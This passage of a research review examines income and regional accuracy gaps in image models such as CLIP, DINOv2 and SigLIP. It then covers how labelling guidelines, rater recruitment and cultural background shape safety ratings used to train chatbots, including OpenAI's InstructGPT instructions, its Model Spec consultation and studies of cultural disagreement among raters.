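Other work suggests that accuracy can improve for poor regions without falling for rich ones. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) compared two CLIP models, each trained on the best-rated 30 percent of a pool of web images. For one model, the researchers translated all the captions into English before selecting that 30 percent. That model did better on GeoDE in every region, with the largest gain in Africa (5.5 percent) and the second largest in Europe.

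GeoDE leaves little room for such gains when a model is already strong. Pouget and colleagues' English-only model scored 91.8 percent on it and the translated version 92.8 percent, although neither classified much more than half of Dollar Street correctly. GeoDE has only 40 classes, and its organisers checked the photographs by hand, whereas Pouget and colleagues had to match Dollar Street's 96 topics loosely to ImageNet categories. GeoDE also probably includes few of the poorest homes, since contributors needed a camera and an internet connection. A score above 90 percent on GeoDE is therefore weak evidence that a model works well for poor households.

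The amount of data matters too. According to *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025), going from 10 billion to 100 billion examples brought significant gains on tests of cultural diversity, but not on Western-oriented tests. A likely explanation is that the smaller set already contains plenty of common Western scenes, while rarer scenes appear often enough to learn from only in the larger set.

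Gustafson and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's accuracy on a class and the number of training images in that class, with correlations from 0.10 to 0.22. This result is compatible with the evidence above, because it leaves open how much the variety of the images explains. A class can have thousands of training images that all show the same kind of object. For example, 5,000 pictures of sofas could all show upholstered ones, with no wooden bench with a blanket on it among them.

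### How much is due to the scenes

Gustafson and colleagues also examined what was different about the photographs that models got wrong. Raters compared each photograph with three typical images of the same class and marked which of sixteen factors, such as pose, background, colour, texture and lighting, set it apart. They marked 3.2 factors per photograph on average.

For each factor, the researchers then calculated an error ratio:

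error ratio = (share of mistakes with the factor − share of all photographs with the factor) ÷ share of all photographs with the factor

Suppose raters marked dark lighting on 10 percent of all photographs and on 25 percent of those the model got wrong. The error ratio is (25 − 10) ÷ 10, or 1.5, which means dark lighting is two and a half times as common among the mistakes as among all photographs. A ratio of zero means the factor is equally common in both groups, and a negative ratio means it is rarer among the mistakes.

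In low-income homes, the factors with the highest ratios for CLIP were texture (1.7), occlusion, where something partly hides the object (1.2), and darker lighting (0.9). In high-income homes, the main problem was that the object appeared too small (2.8). Some ratios for individual object classes were much higher, such as 7.2 for texture in sofas in Africa.

Texture also differed most between rich and poor homes. Raters marked it on 10.2 percent of low-income photographs and 2.0 percent of high-income ones. But it cannot account for most of CLIP's errors in low-income homes, because with a ratio of 1.7 it would be present in only about 28 percent of them.

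One weakness of this method is that Gustafson and colleagues chose as typical images the photographs that another image model had classified correctly with the most confidence. Photographs that differ from these are, almost by definition, harder for such models to classify. The factors therefore describe how difficult photographs differ from easy ones, but do not establish that those differences caused the errors.

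A small experiment gives some evidence that texture plays a causal role. The researchers compared an ordinary model with a version trained to rely less on texture. Accuracy rose from 25.2 to 29.3 percent on low-income photographs that raters had marked for texture, but only from 32.2 to 33.0 percent across all photographs.

Image resolution had almost no correlation with accuracy for any of the models, so lower resolution does not explain their errors on photographs from poor homes.

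Objects in poor homes also vary more in appearance. Nwatu and colleagues used CLIP to find the topics that looked most like a given topic in a given country and income group. For instance, beds in poor Malawian homes resembled walls in rich French ones. For topics from poor homes, 47 percent of the closest matches were unrelated in meaning, compared with 33 percent for rich homes. Because CLIP was used to measure the resemblance, some of this difference may arise because it represents scenes from poor homes less accurately.

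Greene and colleagues tested GPT-4V on about 1,000 photographs from 12 countries on the rental site Airbnb, where hosts tidy and light their rooms to attract guests. The model named the room correctly in 79 percent of photographs from the least developed countries and 82 percent of those from the most developed, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On Dollar Street, the same model had scored 43 and 91 percent. A home's location seems to matter much less than what the photograph shows, although homes rented to travellers are unlikely to be among a country's poorest.

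GPT-4V's accuracy on Airbnb photographs from the United States ranged from 80 percent in lower-income counties to 91 percent in higher-income ones. Presentable photographs therefore do not always remove the accuracy gap between richer and poorer areas, even in a country that is well represented in training data.

The effects of scenes and training images are hard to separate completely. A rough floor or a dim room is difficult for a model partly because few appear in its training images. Better lighting would help with a particular photograph, and so would training on more photographs of dim rooms. The studies do not support assigning fixed shares of the income gap to labels, training and scenes. Pouget and colleagues closed a sixth of the gap with one change to the training data, and other changes might close more.

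### Whether better models close the gap

Models have become much more accurate since 2019, but the accuracy gap between rich and poor households has not closed at the same rate. Several papers use the three income groups from *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (2022). To assign a household to a group, take the logarithm of its monthly income, divide by three and round to the nearest whole number. With natural logarithms, the low group ends at about $90 and the high group begins at about $1,800.

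Meta's DINO models learn from images without labels or captions. *DINOv2* (2023) and *DINOv3* (2025) include results by income. So does *SigLIP 2* (2025), which describes the successor to the model that Pouget and colleagues trained.

| Study | Model | Fall in accuracy from richer to poorer homes |
|---|---|---|
| DeVries and colleagues | Six systems from 2019 | About 10 percent |
| Gustafson and colleagues | CLIP | 25.7 percent |
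| *DINOv2* | DINOv2, largest version | 31.7 percent |
| *DINOv3* | DINOv3, largest version | 23 percent |
| Pouget and colleagues | SigLIP, English captions only | 32.5 points |
| Pouget and colleagues | SigLIP, translated worldwide captions | 27.4 points |
| *SigLIP 2* | SigLIP 2, various sizes | 28.1 to 33.3 points |

The table does not show that the gap has grown since 2019, because the studies used different income groups and different rules for a correct answer. For example, DeVries and colleagues' raters could accept a near match that an automatic comparison would reject. Even figures for the same model can differ. The DINOv2 paper reports a 25.7 percent drop for DINOv2 between Europe and Africa, while the DINOv3 paper reports a drop of just over 17 percent for the same model.

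Comparisons within one paper are safer, and they show modest progress. DINOv3 reduced the relative difference between Europe and Africa from over 17 percent to over 14 percent. SigLIP 2 had a smaller income gap than the original SigLIP for most model sizes, though the difference was usually about one point or less.

The way developers improve a model may affect whether poorer homes benefit most. *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* (2022) describes SEER, a model trained on internet images that nobody had selected or labelled. Its gains over a conventional ImageNet model were larger for poorer homes than for high-income ones. By region, they were smallest for Europe and the Americas.

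*STAMP* (Mahbub and Biswas, September 2026) found the opposite among 27 models trained on ImageNet. It proposes a score for predicting how well a model will cope with unfamiliar images. The score is high if the model gives similar answers to two pictures of the same class and different answers to pictures of different classes. It predicted the models' ranking on Dollar Street with a correlation of 0.94.

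Models with higher scores also had larger accuracy gaps, in percentage points, between high-income and low-income homes (a correlation of 0.75). The relative gap showed no significant trend. In an invented example, one model gets 40 percent right in poor homes and 50 percent in rich ones, and a better model gets 48 and 60 percent. The gap grows from 10 points to 12, but accuracy in poor homes is still four-fifths of accuracy in rich ones.

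The two results are compatible if it matters how a model was improved. SEER used different training data, while the models in Mahbub and Biswas's comparison all learned from ImageNet and differed mainly in design. A better design may help a model learn more from the same pictures without adding the scenes they lack. Neither paper tested this explanation directly.

Mahbub and Biswas's result is also weak evidence about the poorest homes. They used 1,600 photographs from households with $210 to $1,841 a month, so their sample excludes the entire poorest quarter in Nwatu and colleagues' study and falls almost entirely within the middle income group of the other papers. With 27 models, the correlation of −0.38 for the relative gap falls just short of the usual threshold for significance, so better models may be narrowing that gap slightly. Because all 27 are ImageNet classifiers, the result may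 not apply to the chatbots that now describe pictures in free text. The figures for GPT-4V are the closest evidence on those chatbots, but OpenAI released that model in 2023.

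## What written labelling guidelines assume

People are less likely to agree on whether a chatbot's reply is offensive than on whether an object is a bar of soap, so those who commission the ratings have to explain what they mean by "offensive". Labelling guidelines usually do this with definitions, worked examples and rules for close calls. Many projects also check raters' answers against items the researchers labelled themselves, and so treat the researchers' reading of the guidelines as correct.

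Any of these parts can depend on local assumptions. Defining "toxic" as "rude", for example, only helps raters who share an idea of rudeness.

### The InstructGPT instructions, line by line

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes some of the instructions that OpenAI gave to raters working on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The raters read a user's request and several answers, then judged how "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless" each answer was.

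Under the labelling instructions printed in the paper, a helpful answer follows the user's intention. One of the examples covers regional differences: "football" shouldn't mean American football, and "the president" isn't necessarily the US president. This addresses two American assumptions about what words refer to, but the printed instructions contain no similar warning about manners or morals.

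A harmless answer causes no "physical, psychological, or social harm to people", and no harm to institutions "necessary to human wellbeing". Raters had to decide for themselves which institutions those are, and they might disagree about an established church or a monarchy. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, cite research in eight countries which found that views on the harm of sexually explicit language differed strongly between countries, but that people in all eight rated support for mass murder as very harmful.

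Several other terms in the instructions and the rating form leave similar decisions to the rater.

| Wording | What the rater has to decide |
|---|---|
| "offensive language" | Whom it would offend |
| "illegal activity" | Which country's law applies (a 19-year-old can buy beer in Britain but not in the United States) |
| "protected class" | Which groups count (the phrase comes from American discrimination law, and other countries protect different groups) |
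| "polite email", in a sample request | How formal or indirect a polite reply should be |
| "bad real-world advice" | For example, whether an adult should put a career before a parent's wishes |

For close calls, raters normally had to prefer the more truthful and harmless answer. They could choose a much more helpful one if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject was not a "high stakes" one such as medical or legal advice. If they were still unsure, they asked themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant, so the choice then depended on each rater's own idea of good service.

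OpenAI used this order of priorities only for the final tests. While collecting training data, it had asked raters to put helpfulness first. A rater's cultural view of harm has more influence when harmlessness comes first. For example, if a user asks for frank advice on contraception, a rater who believes such advice harms unmarried people would probably choose the frank answer under the training rule and a more guarded one under the test rule.

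Separate instructions defined toxicity as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" text, on a scale from 0 to 2. The middle grade covered text that was slightly toxic "or could be considered toxic by some people". A mildly rude remark that everyone notices therefore gets the same grade as one that most people find harmless but a minority finds deeply insulting.

OpenAI also compared applicants' answers with its researchers' answers and set a flexible minimum of 75 percent agreement. An applicant who carefully and consistently applied a different idea of offensiveness could fail this check. All 19 raters who answered a later survey agreed that the instructions made clear what to do. But people can find the word "offensive" clear and still apply it to different things.

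### One standard or a record of different views

Röttger and colleagues argue that guideline writers should choose between two aims. A prescriptive guideline asks raters to set aside their own views and apply one standard. A social media company needs this if it wants a model to enforce its content rules consistently. A descriptive guideline asks raters for their own views, which a researcher needs to find out who considers a joke hateful.

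A guideline's aim determines how to interpret disagreement between raters. If two raters following a prescriptive guideline give different labels, one of them has made a mistake or the guideline is unclear, and the organisers should correct the label or rewrite the rule. Under a descriptive guideline, the same disagreement may be what the organisers wanted to find, but it could also come from carelessness, and low agreement alone isn't enough to identify the cause. A descriptive project also needs dozens or even hundreds of raters per item to represent a population.

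Röttger and colleagues illustrated the difference with 60 raters, whom they assigned at random to three groups of 20. All the groups labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The researchers measured agreement partly with kappa, a statistic that allows for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

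| Question and guidance | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The raters agreed 73.9 percent of the time, but they would have agreed about two-thirds of the time by chance because one label was much more common than the other.

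People given the short definition agreed with each other no more than people giving personal opinions, and the posts that divided one group did not differ systematically from those that divided the other. People given a one-line definition seem to keep using their own standards. OpenAI's definition of toxicity was about that short, so its scores probably also reflect the raters' own ideas of rudeness, although the rest of the instructions may have reduced this somewhat.

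High agreement does not make a standard fair, because raters can all consistently apply a rule that suits only one country. Röttger and colleagues see an advantage in writing the rule down, because people can then read it and object to it. They also warn that the rule may disregard minority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in drafting it.

### Telling raters about dialect

A small change in the instructions can alter the labels even when the raters come from largely the same population. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied tweets in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. Perspective, a toxicity detector from Google's parent company, gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6 percent and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95 percent, though speakers of the dialect regard both as harmless.

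The researchers traced the problem to human labels. In two widely used collections of tweets, raters were more likely to mark a tweet as offensive or abusive if it contained words typical of the dialect. Among tweets that raters had not labelled offensive, a classifier trained on one of the collections marked 46 percent of those in the dialect as offensive, compared with 9 percent of those in English typical of white Americans. The classifier therefore exaggerated a tendency already present in the labels.

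Sap and colleagues then ran an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk with 1,351 tweets. One group of workers saw only the tweet. A second group also saw its likely dialect, estimated by software, and a third saw the tweet with its author's likely race, inferred from that dialect. Each tweet received five ratings under each condition. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

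| What the raters saw | Could it offend anyone? | Does it offend you? |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Tweet and likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Tweet and author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly reduced ratings of offensiveness to anyone, but only the information about race significantly affected ratings of offensiveness to the workers themselves. The wording of the question made an even larger difference. Among workers who saw only the tweet, the share of "yes" answers was almost 16 percentage points higher for the question about "anyone" than for the one about "you".

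The added instructions identified the dialect, explained that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, and gave examples. Some raters may have followed this hint, and others may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Organisers using a prescriptive guideline want raters to follow the hint, but it distorts the result if the aim is to record raters' own views.

About three-quarters of the workers were white. The experiment therefore shows that instructions can change how a mostly white group of raters judges Black speech, but it does not show how often speakers of the dialect would have agreed with the new labels.

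### Patterns in the worked examples

Worked examples can influence raters without stating any rule. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, examined 14 English-language collections for testing language models, most made up of questions that crowd workers wrote. For each collection, they found the most common phrase pattern in the examples given to the workers, then searched for it in what the workers wrote.

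On average, 73 percent of the examples shared a pattern, which also appeared in about 60 percent of the finished collection. Sometimes the pattern was more common in the workers' writing than in the examples. In one collection, phrases that ask for a name, such as "What is the name", appeared in 36 percent of the examples and nearly 60 percent of the workers' questions.

The resemblance could simply mean that some phrasings suit a task. To test this, Parmar and colleagues asked graduate students to write questions with and without examples to follow. In a task about how long events last, "how long" appeared in 68 percent of the questions written with examples and 38 percent of those written without. In a task about identifying whom a text refers to, 32 percent of the questions written with examples asked for a name, compared with 8 percent of those written without. Only ten people took part,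 but the differences are large.

The patterns also affected the models. When the researchers trained smaller models only on questions that followed the pattern, the models averaged 55.9 on new questions that followed it and 42.2 on other questions. Larger models averaged 54.5 and 50.0, although these two averages leave out the collection with the widest gap. Training on all the questions reduced the difference to 4 points for the smaller models and about 1 point for the larger ones. Even the larger models were tiny by current standards, so the effect on today's models may be weaker.

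DROP, the collection with the widest gap, was meant to test reasoning with numbers. Its most common pattern was "how many" followed by a word such as "yards", "touchdowns" or "field goals", mostly terms from American football. The pattern appeared in 70 percent of the examples shown to workers and 62.5 percent of the questions they wrote. A model trained only on questions with this pattern scored 75.7 on similar questions and 31.8 on the rest. The football terms may have come from the passages the workers were reading as much as from the examples, so DROP is weaker evidence than the experiment with students.

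Parmar and colleagues measured phrasing, not cultural values, but the raters who write example answers for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) do similar work to the workers in their study. If all the sample replies to a bereaved user were secular, these raters might well write mostly secular replies, though the study did not test that. Adding more examples would not necessarily help. The collections in which workers exaggerated the pattern tended to have relatively many examples, so variety probably matters more than quantity.

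### Why raters disagree about safety

When raters disagree, the organisers need to know whether to retrain them, rewrite the guideline or accept that people's values differ. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to infer why raters disagree from the labels alone. They used an existing dataset in which 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations between a user and a chatbot.

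A language model first listed the features of each conversation, such as "user asks for advice" or "model changes the subject". The researchers then fitted a short set of rules to each rater's labels. A rule might predict "unsafe" whenever the user makes a false claim and the chatbot changes the subject. They also fitted rules to safety experts' labels and looked for rules that a rater seemed to follow but the experts did not.

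Some raters misread the task. They were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply, but they marked conversations as unsafe when the user had written something harmful and the chatbot had responded safely. Clearer instructions or better training could fix this.

Other disagreements came from ambiguity in the guideline. Some raters marked a reply as unsafe if the chatbot changed the subject instead of objecting to a harmful remark, and others if it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled both kinds of reply safe, but the guideline did not clearly settle either case.

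Oesterling and colleagues attribute other disagreements to raters' different values. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot replied warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to rate the reply as unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. No rewording of the guideline would satisfy both groups, so somebody has to decide how to accommodate them.

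The researchers acknowledge that the last two categories overlap, since filling a gap in the guideline often means choosing whose values to follow. The study treats changing the subject, for example, both as a gap and as a difference in values between age groups. Which answers look like misreadings also depends on how the experts view the task.

The method identifies what raters disagree about but not why. When the researchers tried it on AI raters, the rules reproduced only 71 to 83 percent of the labels. The study compared groups by gender, age, education and race, but not by country. For cultural bias, the method's main use is to help organisers avoid treating every unusual label as a mistake. Otherwise, they may retrain raters to give up a view that the guideline never ruled out.

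### When an AI model applies the guidelines

Developers increasingly use language models to do the rating. Human raters will often disagree over an unclear rule, which alerts developers to the problem, but a single AI judge can apply one interpretation to every item and make the rule look clear.

The disagreement can return when the developer changes the model used as a judge. Oesterling and colleagues had five language models label replies about drugs and weapons as safe or unsafe. Every pair of models, including those from the same company, gave different labels to 10 to 20 percent of the replies. Small changes in the instructions also affect the labels. Cui and colleagues warn that asking a model "Is this inappropriate?" instead of "Is this morally wrong?" can produce very different answers. They also warn that developers rarely ask the affected communities to review such prompts.

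Some companies now publish long documents that guide both the training and the evaluation of their models. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which the company's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as a mixture of background values and explicit rules. In Röttger and colleagues' terms it is prescriptive, and publishing it lets outsiders challenge the standard. The *Model Spec* (2025) promises updates based on lessons from "serving users across the world".

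One of its rules is that a model should generally fulfil requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum". This protects a user who asks for a religious or a secular argument, but it helps less when a user only mentions a bereavement and asks for neither.

The model has to fill gaps like this in the written rules. Human raters who had only a short definition relied on their own views. If models do something similar, they will rely on what they learned in training, which Zhang and colleagues found tends towards secular and self-expression values in English.

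Anthropic has a comparable document for its Claude models, called a constitution. Oesterling and colleagues quote its requirement to "encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". The wording echoes the first article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which many governments have endorsed. But people who accept all three values can still disagree about whether equality means the same treatment or the same outcome, and whether brotherhood extends to strangers as fully as to family. Oesterling and colleagues point out that making the requirement more precise would mean deciding whose understanding of those values takes precedence.

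### Public input on OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI has asked members of the public to help with such decisions. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes its pilot studies with around 1,000 people as preparation for much broader input. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a later exercise, also with about 1,000 people. They lived in 19 countries, including Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan, and came originally from more than 50. About a third lived in the United States. Participants could explain their choices in their native language but had to be able to read English, which excluded most of the world's population.

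Each participant read 5 to 20 requests on subjects where people's values differ, and ranked four replies to each. OpenAI generated three of the replies to represent different opinions and added one from GPT-4o. An AI judge then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, which the participants did not review.

People agreed with the judge about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. The 80 percent figure is an average over all participants, so agreement could have been much lower in some countries.

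The agreement is also an imperfect measure of support for the Model Spec, because some of it may come from the judge's earlier training and not from the written rules. OpenAI had already trained the judge on data related to human preferences, and it acknowledges that this probably affected how the judge interpreted the document.

OpenAI used the disagreements to draft changes, partly by having a model propose new wording and test whether it made the judge agree more closely with the participants. Researchers also read the participants' explanations and, in one case, noticed that people wanted the chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method had missed.

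According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI revised its guidance on generating political content. It decided not to allow political content tailored to particular audiences and postponed a change on erotica. In its internal review, the company weighed participants' preferences against wider risks such as mass manipulation, which people ranking individual replies had little reason to consider.

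In this exercise, OpenAI concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left "cultural divides where no single default will satisfy everyone" for later work. It suggests that future versions could have several defaults, each reflecting a different set of values. OpenAI did not check with participants that the final proposals matched what they had meant.

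## Who the raters are and where they disagree

Even careful guidelines leave gaps that raters fill with their own judgment, so it matters whom a developer hires. Companies have published little about who their raters are, and much of the public detail concerns one model, InstructGPT.

### Recruitment and screening

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that the raters OpenAI surveyed for a text-summarising project came from a range of countries but were "more likely to be White and American". By 2022 the pool had changed. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a review of how developers collect human feedback, reports that InstructGPT's 40 raters were contractors from the freelancing site Upwork or the data-labelling company Scale AI. Only 19 people answered OpenAI's survey. Of these, 53 percent (about ten people) were in South-East Asia and 17 percent in the United States, three-quarters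 were under 35, and 90 percent had a university degree. *Decoding Alignment* found no such information for GPT-4 or OpenAI's later work.

The contractors who compared answers also wrote requests at the start, because OpenAI did not yet have a model that accepted requests phrased as instructions. A small group therefore helped decide what people might ask, as well as which answers were better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* explains that later requests came mainly from users.

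OpenAI checks applicants' labels against those of its own researchers, which can filter out non-Western standards even among raters who live outside the West. Suppose a hiring test has 20 passages. Almost everyone agrees on 14 of them, and the other six depend on how much respect a person thinks young people should show their elders. An applicant who differs from the researchers on all six agrees with them 70 percent of the time and falls below OpenAI's 75 percent minimum. If OpenAI hired ten people in Manila with this test, all ten might share the researchers' view of the six passages, and a table of raters' nationalities would not show that. The example is invented, and OpenAI applied its minimum flexibly, so the size of the real effect is unknown.

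Language and education narrow the pool further. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that developers expect raters to be well educated and to have excellent English. In many countries, the people who meet both requirements are a fairly small and prosperous group. If income is a better guide to values than nationality, as Taras argues, these raters may share more values with the developers than with their poorer neighbours.

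Developers have also sent safety labelling to low-wage countries. In January 2023 TIME published Perrigo's investigation, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*. The workers' employer was Sama, a San Francisco firm with staff in Kenya, Uganda and India. OpenAI began sending Sama tens of thousands of passages in November 2021, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI and Sama hired underpaid Workers in Kenya to filter toxic content* (2023). The workers took home $1.32 to $2 an hour, and OpenAI used their labels to build a system that detects toxic text, according to a summary of the investigation by the technology site MobileSyrup.

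The workers' location is weak evidence that Kenyan values influenced ChatGPT. OpenAI, the client, needed particular kinds of toxic text labelled, so the workers probably had little say over what counted as toxic. Some passages described child abuse, murder or torture, and views on these probably differ little between countries.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes an attempt to recruit more widely. Its 1,500 participants came from 75 countries, talked to chatbots about subjects including values and controversies, and rated the answers. Each rating links to a profile of the person who gave it, so other researchers can check who disagreed with whom. But more than 40 percent of the participants came from the United States and the United Kingdom, partly because the researchers wanted a sample from each country that matched its census. All the participants were crowd workers who spoke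 English.

### Separating culture from age, gender and ethnicity

Raters in two countries may disagree because one group is younger or includes more women, rather than because of culture. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) looked for safety datasets that could separate these effects. Among 1,062 candidate records, it found only eight datasets that reported both the raters' demographics and where they came from. The largest is D3, from *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), in which 4,309 people in 21 countries rated online comments for offensiveness.

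None of the eight recorded which culture raters felt they belonged to, so Saakyan and colleagues inferred it from country. They used the cultural zones on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which group countries with similar values and histories. The zones don't always follow geography; the Philippines, for example, is in the Latin American zone.

For raters who have moved, it matters which country researchers use to classify them. After researchers removed incomplete records, the remaining PRISM participants had been born in 69 countries but lived in only 34. Saakyan and colleagues preferred country of birth or longest residence to country of current residence, because a recent immigrant may not have adopted local values. They trusted nationality less, since a person with two passports may report whichever brings better-paid work. In PRISM, country of birth did predict safety ratings better than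 country of residence.

The researchers then fitted a multilevel model, which is a way to separate several influences on the same rating. In simplified notation, it is:

Hᵢⱼ = β₀ + b·Dᵢ + c·Cᵢ + uᵢ + vⱼ + εᵢⱼ

- Hᵢⱼ is the harm rating that rater i gives to item j.
- β₀ is the starting level, before any adjustment.
- Dᵢ stands for the rater's age, gender and, where available, ethnicity, and b for the effect of each.
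- Cᵢ stands for the rater's cultural zone, and c for the effect of each zone.
- uᵢ is the rater's own tendency to be strict or lenient.
- vⱼ is how harmful the item seems to raters in general.
- εᵢⱼ is whatever remains, including carelessness and changes of mind.

For example, on a scale from 0 to 4, the starting level might be 1.0. A nasty comment adds 1.5, a lenient rater subtracts 0.5, and the rater's zone adds 0.2, for a total of 2.2. If the actual rating is 2, the remainder is −0.2. For yes-or-no ratings, the researchers used a version that predicts the odds of a "yes".

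To test whether culture matters beyond demographics, they fitted the model with and without the zones and checked whether including the zones improved the fit to the ratings by more than chance would explain. They also measured how much the zones reduced the variance of uᵢ, the unexplained differences in strictness between raters.

| Dataset | What people rated | Raters | Did zones improve the fit? | Reduction in variance between raters |
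|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | AI-generated images | 636 | No | None |
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in AI-generated images | 379 | Yes | 18.5% |
| PRISM | Their own chatbot conversations | 1,303 | Yes | 1.1% |
| DICES-990 | Chatbot conversations | 119 | Yes | 6.5% |
| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 505 | No | 2.1% |
| D3 | Offensive comments | 4,309 | Yes | 4.8% |
| CREHate | Toxic posts | 1,039 | Yes | 1.1% |
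| Severity | Kinds of harmful content | 1,416 | Yes | 3.2% |

Cultural zone improved the prediction of ratings in six of the eight datasets. NLPositionality was a poor test because 97 percent of its raters came from one zone. In DIVE, zones predicted the ratings on their own but did not improve the prediction once the model included demographics. All of DIVE's raters lived in Britain or the United States, and for them ethnicity and birthplace may provide much the same information.

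Three of the six positive results have weaknesses. D3 and CulturalFrames did not record ethnicity, so in those two studies "beyond demographics" means only beyond age and gender. In CulturalFrames, raters from each culture also judged a separate set of pictures, so a difference in ratings between zones might only reflect different pictures. PRISM's participants each rated their own conversations, so a difference between zones might come from what people chose to ask.

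That leaves DICES-990, CREHate and Severity, which recorded ethnicity and had people from different countries rate the same material. Zones improved the fit in all three, although DICES-990 compares only India with the United States. People from different countries also rated the same comments in D3, which has by far the most ratings. Together these four are good evidence that culture has some effect of its own.

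Saakyan and colleagues also tested whether culture changes the effect of demographics, for instance whether young women differ from older men in the same way everywhere. They found evidence of such a change only in D3. This was the only dataset whose organisers had balanced age and gender within each zone, so the tests may have been unable to detect a change in the other seven.

### Comments that only one quadrant finds harmful

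Leaving cultures out of a rater pool does the most damage when people from those cultures would have objected to something that everyone else accepts. To estimate how often this happens, Saakyan and colleagues sorted raters into the four cultural quadrants, which are broader than zones and so contain more raters per item. They call an item "culturally sensitive" if exactly one quadrant would judge it unsafe, which means that a pool without that quadrant would pass it as safe.

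A simple majority is unreliable when a quadrant has only a few raters, so the researchers estimated the probability that most people in the quadrant would find the item harmful. They began with a uniform prior, which treats every share of people who would object, from 0 to 100 percent, as equally likely, then updated it with the votes. If k of n raters call the item unsafe, the share follows a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution. The probability of a harmful verdict, H, is the probability that this share exceeds one half.

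A quadrant's sensitivity score is its own H multiplied by (1 − H) for each of the other quadrants. If the quadrants' views are independent, this is the probability that only that quadrant would find the item harmful. An item with a score above 0.5 is classed as culturally sensitive.

One comment in D3 calls something disgusting and asks how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church will take "to wise up". None of the eight raters from the secular, self-expression quadrant found it harmful, but all five from the traditional, self-expression quadrant did. If these were the only quadrants with enough raters, the calculation is:

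- Secular, self-expression: 0 of 8 votes gives H = 0.5⁹, or about 0.002.
- Traditional, self-expression: 5 of 5 votes gives H = 1 − 0.5⁶, or about 0.984.
- Score for the traditional quadrant: 0.984 × (1 − 0.002), or about 0.98.

Sometimes the more secular quadrant is the one that objects. One post in CREHate praised Uganda for resisting "violent homosexuality". Eleven of 15 raters from the secular, self-expression quadrant called the post harmful, compared with one of five from the secular, survival quadrant. The score, calculated by the same method, is about 0.86.

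On average across six datasets, 10.5 percent of items were culturally sensitive, and the rate was between 10.9 and 13.9 percent in the four datasets with a substantial number of items. CulturalFrames and PRISM could not be included because people from different quadrants had not rated the same items. In DIVE, DICES-990 and D3, most of the sensitive items were ones that only raters in the traditional, survival quadrant found harmful.

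The average falls to 3.4 percent when the threshold is 0.7 instead of 0.5, and to 0.4 percent at 0.9, so it does not show that a tenth of a developer's safety labels are wrong. The comment about the Church is also unusually clear, as only about three of D3's 4,453 usable comments scored above 0.95.

The lower threshold includes some disagreements that arise by chance. A quadrant needs only three raters to count, so two votes out of three in one quadrant and none out of three in another give a score of 0.64. If one of those two raters had voted differently, the item would no longer qualify. If everyone in both quadrants were equally likely to call a comment harmful or harmless, the quadrants would not differ, but with three raters in each, the rule would still mark the comment as culturally sensitive 22 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent at a threshold of 0.7. Most real items had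 more raters, which makes these chance results rarer, except for comments that divide people about evenly.

The count is also higher because, on most of the datasets with a graded scale, the researchers treated any rating above the lowest as "unsafe". They did this because they considered a missed harm worse than a false alarm. A quadrant that finds a comment slightly offensive therefore counts the same as one that finds it appalling.

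Even a real difference between groups of raters does not settle what a developer should do. Saakyan and colleagues warn that always siding with the group that objects could make models refuse too much or amount to censorship. A chatbot that avoided every remark like the one about the Church would spare some religious users an insult but make it harder for others to criticise a powerful institution.

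### How much culture explains

Culture accounts for a small part of the differences between raters. Across the eight datasets, adding zones to demographics reduced the variance between raters by an average of 4.6 percent, or 2.7 percent without the CulturalFrames dataset. Zones alone reduced the variance by 5.1 percent, and demographics alone by 5.3 percent.

D3 had similar results. Davani and colleagues recruited at least 450 people in each of eight world regions and had each person rate the offensiveness of 40 comments, including five attention checks, on a scale from 0 to 4. Average ratings ranged from 0.80 in Oceania and the region around China to 1.19 in the Arab countries. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed by more than chance would explain. But differences between individuals accounted for 39.5 percent of the variance in ratings, compared with 2.9 percent for country and 0.7 percent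 for region, so two people from the same country could easily differ more than the averages of two countries.

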